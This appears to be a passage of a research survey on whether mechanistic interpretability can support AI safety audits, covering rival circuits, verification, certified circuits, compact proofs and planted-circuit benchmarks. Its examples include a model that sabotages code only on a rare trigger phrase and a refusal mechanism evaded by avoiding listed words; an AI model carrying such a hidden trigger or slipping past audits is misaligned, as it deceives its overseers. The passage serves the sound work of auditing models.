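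Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which a swap activates a direction that is dormant in normal use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention may involve such directions and still be faithful. That reply doesn't show that parasite features are faithful, because both of their directions may be active in normal use while the connection between them is false. Requiring a unique alignment wouldn't rule out parasite features, since the only alignment that passes a test could be a parasite.

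### Many circuits for one task

Real language models also have different circuits that pass the same test. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for several circuits in GPT-2 that complete the sentences about Mary and John. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and both chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. They shared only 96 connections. Twenty such searches produced circuits that used 7,382 different connections in total, of which 11 appeared in every circuit.

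One explanation is that each connection contributes a little to the output, and a model has an enormous number of possible sets of connections, so many different sets add up to nearly the same total. Small differences between these totals don't matter as long as the right name still scores higher than the wrong one.

By the same argument, a stricter test may help, because it allows smaller differences. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next words.

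Chen and colleagues also argue that the circuits have no essential core. In their experiments, no single connection was indispensable, but three together were hard to replace. Those three alone produced the right name 86.7% of the time. Deleting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two lowered it to about 31%. Searches that couldn't use any of the three found no good circuit for the whole task, and succeeded only after the researchers split the sentences by the order of the names.

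Different circuits may be samples of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that only requires copying a word from earlier in the text. Circuits found with rare words looked different from circuits found with common words. But connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most kinds of word recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to use one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits in those networks differed in function as well as in structure.

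For the questions that combine two facts, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Overwriting all 12 with their values from a question about the first fact alone usually made the model answer with that fact instead. In the Lion King example, the answer changed from Scar, the killer, to Simba, the main character. Often a few neurons were enough. Among the questions where overwriting the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

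Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the model favoured the right answer by a small margin, but for only 4 of 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. The groups had similar effects on rephrased versions of the same question but much weaker effects on other questions. An auditor who found the "Simba neurons" would therefore know little about how the model combines facts in general.

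### Consistent or specific, but not both

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured two properties that a circuit needs before it can describe how a model does a task. The circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts appear from one example to the next, and specific, meaning that removing it harms that task more than others.

They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts as that example's circuit Cᵢ. The circuit S for the whole task contains the parts that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. The two measures are

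reuse = average over examples of (parts in both S and Cᵢ) / (parts in Cᵢ)

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

The results depended on what counted as a component. Components here are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are the layers of neurons between the attention heads.

| Parts | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
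| --- | --- | --- |
| Components | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Component circuits are consistent largely because they contain the same components regardless of the task. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Removing these components harms not only addition but everything else too. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried on one model, behaved much like the neuron circuits.

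The table gives results for one method of scoring parts. A second method showed the same contrast, with a larger specificity gap of 5.4 points for components, but it picked out different circuits. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

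Li and Subramani acknowledge that models may generalise by reusing components, in which case the shared components deserve study in their own right. But an auditor can't call them the model's "deception circuit" just because removing them stops the model from deceiving. The auditor also has to show that removing them leaves other abilities mostly intact.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

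People often explain one thing in several compatible ways. For example, a list of attention heads and an algorithm that operates on names can describe the same mechanism at two levels. This doesn't explain the XOR results, because the researchers deliberately held the aim and level of explanation fixed. Incompatible theories also sometimes coexist in science. Méloux and colleagues cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

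A more practical reply is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model's behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects which maps to allow with generalisation and prediction. On that view, the non-linear map that failed on new names had not found an algorithm in the model. This is a good reason to test every map on unfamiliar inputs, but such tests can miss spurious explanations, since the parasite features also worked on held-out inputs.

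Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Requiring an explanation to work across several tasks or kinds of input seems more promising. In the copying study, this kind of testing showed that circuits with different structures did the same job.

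### When rivals disagree about a dangerous input

Rival explanations that pass the same tests are a problem for an audit only when they disagree about other inputs that matter to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can make arbitrarily different claims about unseen data.

Suppose a model has two detectors. K is 1 if a request contains a word on a list of dangerous words, and M is 1 if the meaning of the request is harmful. The model refuses when 2K + M is above 1.5. Half of the auditor's test requests are harmful and contain a listed word, and the other half are harmless and contain none. So K and M are equal on every test request, and each averages 0.5.

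The auditor tests two circuits by ablation, replacing whichever detector is outside the circuit with its average.

| Request | Whole model, 2K + M | Keyword circuit, 2K + 0.5 | Meaning circuit, 1 + M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless test | 0, complies | 0.5, complies | 1, complies |
| Harmful test | 3, refuses | 2.5, refuses | 2, refuses |
| Harmful, in code words | 1, complies | 0.5, complies | 2, refuses |

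Both circuits match the model on every test. An auditor who happened to find the meaning circuit would report that the model refuses harmful requests because it recognises what they mean. This report would be falsely reassuring, because the model helps anyone who avoids the listed words.

The test for circuit completeness would reveal the mistake. With M ablated, the whole model still refuses the harmful tests, but the meaning circuit always scores 1.5 and refuses nothing. A swap would also reveal it, because copying K from a harmless request into a harmful one gives a score of 1, and the model complies. Once the auditor has both explanations, the quickest check is to run a request, even a harmless one, for which the explanations predict different results. For example, a harmless question that contains a listed word scores 2 in the whole model, which refuses it. The same question scores 1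 in the meaning circuit, so the model should answer it if the meaning explanation is right.

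## What can an explanation show about inputs nobody tested?

The keyword circuit and the meaning circuit agreed on every request the auditor tried, but they disagreed on harmful requests written in code words. An absence claim covers every input in D, including those requests, so an explanation that matches the model on average, or even on every tested input, doesn't show whether the claim is true.

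### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 coding requests at random and finds no sabotage in the replies. If the model sabotages a share p of such requests, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The probability of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n.

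Suppose the model sabotages code only when a certain phrase appears, which happens in one request in a million. It would pass this audit 99.7% of the time, and over 100 million requests it would sabotage about 100 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and those tests could still miss a rarer trigger.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every case of sabotage. If the check catches only half of them, the limit doubles to two in a thousand. Auditors can estimate the detection rate by running the check on models with planted behaviours.

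The confidence also holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled. If some requests are up to 50 times as common after release as in the sample, the limit rises to 50 × 0.001, or one in twenty. If the sample left out a kind of request, the tests give no limit for it, and an attacker who knows the phrase can include it in every request.

### Agreement everywhere

An explanation can support an absence claim if it stays close to the model on the untested inputs too. Let f(x) be a score for the bad behaviour, which occurs when f(x) is above 0.5, and let E(x) be the score that the explanation predicts. If

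|f(x) − E(x)| ≤ 0.1 for every x in D

and E(x) is never above 0.4, then f(x) is never above 0.5. When the explanation is simple, the condition on E may be easy to check. The condition on the difference is the hard one, and a small average error doesn't meet it. With an average error of 0.001, E could be exactly right on 999 inputs in 1,000 and wrong by 1 on the other.

Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove statements about every input in a set. The user specifies the set and which outputs are unsafe. The verifier then computes a region that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. If the region contains no unsafe output, the proof is complete.

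Here is a small example. One component passes a number h through unchanged, and its replacement computes ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h), which also equals h. For h between −1 and 1, a verifier can enclose each ReLU between two parallel lines:

½h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ ½h + ½

−½h ≤ ReLU(−h) ≤ −½h + ½

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the replacement lies between h − ½ and h + ½. The verifier has therefore proved that the two components never differ by more than ½, when in fact they are always equal. Its guarantees are sound, but the bounds it proves are often wider than the true difference.

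In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier to find circuits in small image classifiers. They required each circuit's output to stay within a fixed tolerance of the whole network's output for every image in a small neighbourhood of the given images. To check this, they fed the same input to the network and a copy of the circuit, and had the verifier bound the difference between the outputs.

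They also found circuits in the usual way, by checking agreement on sampled images. Across four tasks, including handwritten digits and traffic signs, only 9.5% to 46.5% of those circuits matched the network throughout the neighbourhood, while all the verified circuits did. The verified circuits were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they averaged 19.2 filters, compared with 16.5 for the circuits found by sampling, but each took an average of 2,971 seconds to find instead of 0.23 seconds.

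Hadad and colleagues applied the same idea to ablation. They required a circuit to work for every value that the activations outside it take as the input varies over a neighbourhood, rather than only with those activations fixed at zero or an average. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with a fixed value met this requirement, depending on the task and the value. This is a good answer to the complaint that the choice of ablation is arbitrary. But the neighbourhoods contain only images with slightly altered pixels, so a new photograph would usually fall outside them.

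### Replacement networks under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, brought verification to language models. They asked whether the features an auditor reads off a replacement network stay the same when somebody rewords a sentence. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, picked a word with many meanings in each, and reworded the text before it at three levels:

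- minor, which replaces one word with a synonym from a dictionary database;
- medium, which replaces all the content words before the chosen word;
- major, in which another language model rephrases the sentence.

For each sentence, they recorded the activations that the rewordings produced at the chosen word and took the smallest box containing those activations. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from the original 20. They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If the two lists share 10 features, the index is 10/30, or 0.33.

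The table gives the average overlap across layers, with the worst layer in brackets.

| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.35) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.33 (0.20) | 0.31 (0.20) |
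| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.30) |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.45 (0.26) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.29 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.12) |

These figures are for points in the box, which may not be the activations of any sentence. If two rewordings give the activations (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box also contains (1, 1), which neither produced. The same limitation applies to the paper's lead example, a request about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. On the original sentence, four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology, and the attack removed all four. The rewording changed only "someone"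 to "somebody", but the features disappeared at a point the search had found in the box. Ladner and Althoff don't report that they disappeared for the reworded sentence itself.

### δ-equivalence

Stable features are worthless if they have nothing to do with the model. A replacement network that always activated the same harmless features would score a perfect 1 on overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also test whether the replacement computes nearly the same thing as the original. They call the two δ-equivalent on a box if, for every activation h in the box,

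maxᵢ |hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for a sparse autoencoder

maxᵢ |MLP(h)ᵢ − TC(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for a transcoder

No coordinate of the replacement's output may be off by more than δ anywhere in the box. A search for points that break this bound gives a lower limit on the smallest δ that works, and a verifier gives an upper limit. The procedure starts the verifier at δ = 100 or higher, halves δ after each success, doubles it after each failure, and then narrows the range. This takes about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

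In layer 1 of GPT-2, the autoencoder's δ was typically below 1, which is about how much the paraphrases changed the model's own activations. In later layers, δ was much larger. Its lower and upper limits both rose, so a loose verifier can't fully explain the increase. In layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median δ was between 0.055 and 0.225 for minor rewordings and between 0.187 and 1.935 for major ones.

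They then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of the region of possible errors. This cut the median certified bound by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74.4 to 13.9.

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the median bound was still about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 870. The boxes typically reached only 0.7 from centre to edge. Retraining also made the autoencoder worse close to the original sentences, where the median bound rose from 11 to 30 for boxes that reached only 0.01 from the centre.

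Retraining also did little to stabilize the features an auditor would read. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value anywhere in the box. Only two or three of the original 20 met this condition, and the verifier can't determine whether the others stay. Ladner and Althoff think the instability comes partly from the model itself, because it changed its predicted next word on 21% of minor paraphrases. A faithful explanation should change when the computation does, so low overlap alone doesn't show that the replacement network is at fault.

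The guarantee doesn't cover every step from the input sentence to the explanation either. Ladner and Althoff built the box for each layer from recorded activations, and an unlisted paraphrase could produce an activation outside it. To cover the whole model, they would have to show that each layer maps every activation in its box into the next layer's box. Their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. A replacement network with too few features may also have none for the dangerous behaviour.

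### Circuits that survive a change of examples

A different kind of certificate concerns the examples researchers use to find a circuit. Adding or removing a few can change which components the method selects. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs an existing method on 1,000 random subsamples of the examples and counts how often it selects each component. A component goes into the circuit if the share of subsamples in which it is selected is reliably above a threshold τ, and stays out if the share in which it is not selected is reliably above τ. Otherwise the certification procedure abstains, which also leaves the component out.

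The certificate follows from a short argument. Let q be the chance that a subsample omits any given example, and suppose somebody changes r examples. With probability qʳ, the subsample omits all the changed ones, so the selection is the same as before. The vote share can therefore fall by at most 1 − qʳ, and the component keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − qʳ) ≥ ½, or r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log q

For image classifiers they used τ = 0.95 and q = 0.6, which gives r = 1, so the certificate covers adding, removing or replacing one image out of 50. For GPT-2 the certificates cover between 8 and 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. They got the largest figures with q = 0.99, at which a subsample contains one prompt on average and 37% of subsamples are empty.

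Certifying a circuit takes little extra time because the program stores each example's scores and reuses them. A certified circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary one. The certification has a confidence of 99.9%.

The theorem states that a component's status stays the same after the changes, but the proof shows only that the component keeps its majority. With τ = 0.95 and one changed image, its share could drop to 0.55. A rerun would then abstain and leave the component out.

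A stable circuit can also be unfaithful to the network it is meant to explain. On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits classified 95% correctly, ordinary circuits 83% and the full network 78%. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept, but they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would have scored 100% on crocodiles. Because the certified circuits classify most of the second set correctly, they can't show an auditor why the network fails on those photographs.

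So the certificate protects against an unlucky choice of examples. It doesn't bound what the circuit or the model does on a new input.

### Proofs of accuracy

Researchers can also turn a mechanistic explanation into a proof about the whole model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. According to their explanation, the model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

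The model has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. The explanation allows shortcuts. For example, if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, each made from at most three distinct numbers in an input, it must also be right on that input. For anything the explanation leaves out, the proof has to assume the worst possible value.

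| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the rule that larger numbers get more attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining uncertain terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Among short proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was generally better for models that the explanation fitted more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a good explanation should give a tight guarantee from a short proof.

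Even 95.31% is far too low for an absence claim, though, because it leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong. An auditor would need a guarantee of 100% over either all inputs or the dangerous ones.

Deeper networks make this much harder because worst-case errors multiply. If a layer can stretch a difference by a factor K and the explanation adds a new error e at each layer, the bound after layer l is

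εₗ = K · εₗ₋₁ + e

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. Real errors often cancel, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone can show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one layer. When they approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

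They also had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate them from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. The main test used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds are informative for a single block of neurons but vacuous for the whole model, mainly because several features act on the same neuron. A training penalty reduced this overlap, raising the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. This makes the proofs easier, but they are not yet useful for a whole model.

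### Why guarantees are hard to compute

Faster computers may not be enough to close the gap. Checking an absence claim means deciding whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that this kind of problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even very simple ones. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

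Finding the right circuit is hard as well. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish local circuits, which match the network on known inputs, from global ones, which match it on every input. Finding a small circuit that matches on even one input is NP-hard. The problem remains hard in shallow networks, and many of the problems they study have no efficient approximation either. Some global searches belong to a complexity class thought to be harder still, because checking each candidate circuit already requires ruling out a mismatch on every input.

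One way out is to ask for less. Hadad and colleagues compare four meanings of "minimal" on a toy network whose six parts compute

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0

where ⊕ is XOR. The network combines all six with XOR, and the result is always x₂.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
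| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Part 1 |

Repeated halving can find a quasi-minimal circuit in a network with a million parts using only about 20 checks, but the circuit can contain many parts that do nothing. Even 20 checks may be too many if each has to cover a continuous region of inputs.

These are worst-case results, and an auditor's particular network may be easier than the worst case. In practice, verifiers do succeed on small networks. Adolfi and colleagues proved their results for multi-layer perceptrons, which are also a component of transformers.

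### The distance to a frontier model

Nobody has used these methods to prove an absence claim about a frontier model. The verified circuits come from small image classifiers, and the useful whole-model accuracy proofs come from tiny networks trained on a single task. The paraphrase guarantees cover language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, but only one layer at a time.

Training models and replacement networks to be easier to verify could help, as Ladner and Althoff propose. Verifiers are also improving quickly. But a verifier needs a precise description of the unsafe outputs. This is easy to write for a classifier. For example, an output could count as unsafe if "stop sign" doesn't have the highest score. For a model that writes software, the auditor would have to define sabotage as a set of outputs and describe every request the model may receive.

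## How well do methods recover mechanisms that were built in?

Nobody can yet prove much about a large model, so an auditor who relies on a method needs a record of how often that method is right. For claims about mechanisms, building that record requires test models whose mechanisms are already known.

Faithfulness scores can't show how well a method recovers a mechanism, because a faithful circuit may still be the wrong one, and a score can be compared only with other scores. Researchers have often treated published circuits as the correct answer instead, especially Wang and colleagues' circuit for how GPT-2 completes the sentences about Mary and John. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) show in *INTERPBENCH* why this is risky. They replaced each component's activation with its value on another sentence and counted how often the answer changed. Replacing the first MLP block's activation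 changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the published circuit omits that block because Wang and colleagues never studied it. A method that correctly reported the block would therefore be marked wrong.

The first tests with planted answers used images. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues wrote captions onto photographs, some of them false, to tell whether a classifier relied on the caption or the picture. A year later Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim pasted objects such as dogs into scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, so the dog should matter more to the first network. Yona and Greenfeld's test with espresso and baboon images is of the same kind. These tests establish which pixels should matter, but not how the network uses them.

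### From a program to a network

Researchers can build a whole mechanism into a model by writing it as a program and translating the program into weights. Gail Weiss and colleagues designed the language RASP for this in 2021. Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. Select-aggregate operations choose which other positions to read from for each position and average their values, as an attention head does.

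This program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
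| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns such programs into transformers. It works in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, in which the tokens lead to is_x, and is_x and the positions lead to frac_prevs.
2. It lists the values each variable can take. With at most three tokens, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
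3. It translates each operation into a ready-made block. Here is_x becomes an MLP block and frac_prevs an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that is_x comes before frac_prevs.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. Transformer layers alternate between attention and MLP blocks, starting with attention, so the network also has an idle attention layer at the beginning and an idle MLP layer at the end.

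We can now predict the result of an intervention. If we overwrite is_x at position 2 with a 1, the output at position 4 must rise from 1/2 to 3/4. A method that assigns the computation to one of the idle layers is wrong.

### Planting the mechanism by training

In compiled networks, most weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a dimension, whereas trained networks pack many features into the same dimensions. A method could therefore do well on a compiled network just by picking out whatever isn't zero. Lindner and colleagues compressed their networks' residual streams to make variables overlap, but Gupta and colleagues point out that components that did nothing before compression still do nothing afterward.

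For their InterpBench collection, Gupta and colleagues instead use the compiled network to train an ordinary transformer. They first choose which of the transformer's components should represent each of the program's variables. Then they train it with interchange interventions, the same swaps used to test causal abstraction. If swapping a variable changes the program's output from 5 to 14, swapping the matching component has to change the transformer's output from 5 to 14 too.

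Atticus Geiger and colleagues had introduced this kind of training in 2022, but it has a loophole. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the transformer has three components that compute

A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x

and adds them up. Only A is supposed to be in the circuit. At x = 1 the output is 5. Swapping in A's value from x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, exactly as the program predicts. But swapping in B's value from x = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so B also affects the output, and the training never notices because it only ever swaps A.

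Strict interchange intervention training closes the loophole by swapping the other components too and penalising any change in the output:

loss = w₁ · (error after swapping a component in the circuit) + w₂ · (error after swapping one outside it) + w₃ · (error with no swap)

The researchers choose the weights w. They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until every swap in a validation set, inside or outside the circuit, gave the right output.

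InterpBench has 86 models, 85 of which come from RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of those programs, and the other 59 are from an existing collection called TracrBench. The remaining model contains a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit. Each model does one small job, such as flagging spam by keyword or removing repeated tokens.

The trained weights look much more natural than the compiled ones. For the program that counts "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues compared each network's weight distribution with that of a normally trained network, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The compiled network scored 6.87 and the InterpBench one 0.16. This is a weak test of realism, because shuffling a network's weights would destroy its mechanism but leave the distribution unchanged.

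### Does the planted circuit hold up?

Gupta and colleagues also tested their models with ablations they hadn't used in training. When they replaced single components with their averages, components outside the circuit almost never mattered. Those components mattered more when replaced with zeros. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing tokens, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs. They concede that this may mean the planted circuits are "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

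A harder test replaces everything outside the circuit at once. When the replacements were average values, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Accuracy was zero for the program that counts "x" tokens, because no output came within 0.05 of the original. Allowing an error of 0.25 raises accuracy to 84%, but that is lenient because the right answers all lie between 0 and 1. Effects too small to notice one at a time may add up when everything is replaced together.

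So the answer key is better than the one for GPT-2, but it isn't perfect.

### Five methods and their scores

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit discovery methods on the 16 main models. ACDC removes connections one at a time and discards those whose removal hardly changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effects from a single gradient calculation, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does. The other two methods are versions of subnetwork probing, which learns which components or which connections to keep.

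They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a random connection from the planted circuit ranks above a random connection from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC and EAP-IG scored highest, with no significant difference between them, and EAP scored lowest. ACDC clearly beat the component version of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand. ACDC also beat the connection version (p = 0.028), but that difference would not be significant after the usual correction for ten pairwise comparisons.

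Two years later, Tan, Maynard and colleagues reran all five on 16 cases in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). The table gives medians, and its last two columns come from circuits no larger than the planted one. Precision is the share of reported connections that are in the planted circuit, and recall is the share of the planted circuit that the method reports.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
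| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The best methods still miss about two fifths of the planted circuit, even though their AUROCs look excellent. This is possible because the circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of all connections, or about 15 in a network with 262. At an AUROC of 0.975, the average circuit connection still ranks below about six of the 247 others, so several of the 15 can easily fall outside the top 15. An auditor should ask for precision and recall, since a claim about a mechanism is a claim about particular parts.

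EAP ranked last in 2024 but now beats both versions of subnetwork probing. Tan and colleagues used a different selection of cases and chose each method's settings on validation data, and either difference could explain the change. The order at the top also depends on how the AUROC is computed. When they computed it from circuits at ten fixed sizes instead of from every possible cutoff, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC dropped well down the list.

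### Learning to find circuits

Established methods start from scratch on each model. Tan and colleagues focused mainly on a new approach, which trains a graph neural network on models with known circuits so that it can recognise circuits in models it hasn't seen. This takes many examples, and the test cases should not repeat the training cases.

To enlarge the suite, they tried to train transformers to implement 30 more TracrBench programs. In 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. They then searched the whole collection for near-duplicates and found that 48 of the InterpBench models had the same circuit as one of eight others, if the query, key and value inputs of each attention head were treated as one. After these and a few other exclusions, 25 cases remained for cross-validation and 16 for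 the final test. These 41 cases form only 23 groups of related programs or circuits, so a result on "86 models" covers much less variety than 86 unrelated models would.

On the held-out cases, the learned method had a median AUROC of 0.946 at the ten fixed sizes, and 0.926 when the researchers stopped it from passing information between neighbouring connections. With circuits no larger than the planted one, its precision was 0.53 and its recall was 0.46, both lower than those of ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG.

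Because the planted connections were known, it was also possible to check whether faithful circuits are correct. The component version of subnetwork probing preserved the models' behaviour better than the learned method did, scoring 0.861 against 0.820 on a measure that averages faithfulness over circuit sizes. But it ranked the planted connections less accurately, with an average precision of 0.352 against 0.489, so choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the method that was worse at finding them.

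### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark can check

The most prominent benchmark in this area, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has very little ground truth. It covers four tasks and has two tracks with public leaderboards.

The first track is for finding circuits. For the four ordinary language models, which range from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, it scores faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and combines the results. One of its two measures is the average distance from perfect faithfulness:

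distance = ∫ |1 − faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of connections| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Lower is better. Only a fifth model, with a planted circuit for the Mary and John sentences, has an answer key.

The two kinds of score can disagree badly. The most direct method ablates each connection in turn and measures the exact effect. On GPT-2 it had the best distance for the Mary and John task, 0.02. On the planted model its AUROC was 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of random scores, while the best method reached 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that effects measured one connection at a time don't predict the effect of removing several. A method that uses no interventions scored 0.71 on the planted model, level with one version of EAP-IG, but its distance on GPT-2 was much worse, 0.42 compared with 0.03 for that version.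 With only one planted model, it is unclear how much of this disagreement is due to chance.

In the second track, methods try to locate where a model stores a variable of a proposed algorithm, and they are scored by interchange intervention accuracy. The track has no planted answers, so a low score is ambiguous. In two-digit addition, the best alignment for the "carry the one" variable reached 65% in Llama and 44% in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may contain no such variable, or may store it in a non-linear form. High scores are ambiguous too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues later tested the same "carry the one" hypothesis and produced the predicted swaps using two dimensions that Llama hardly needs for addition.

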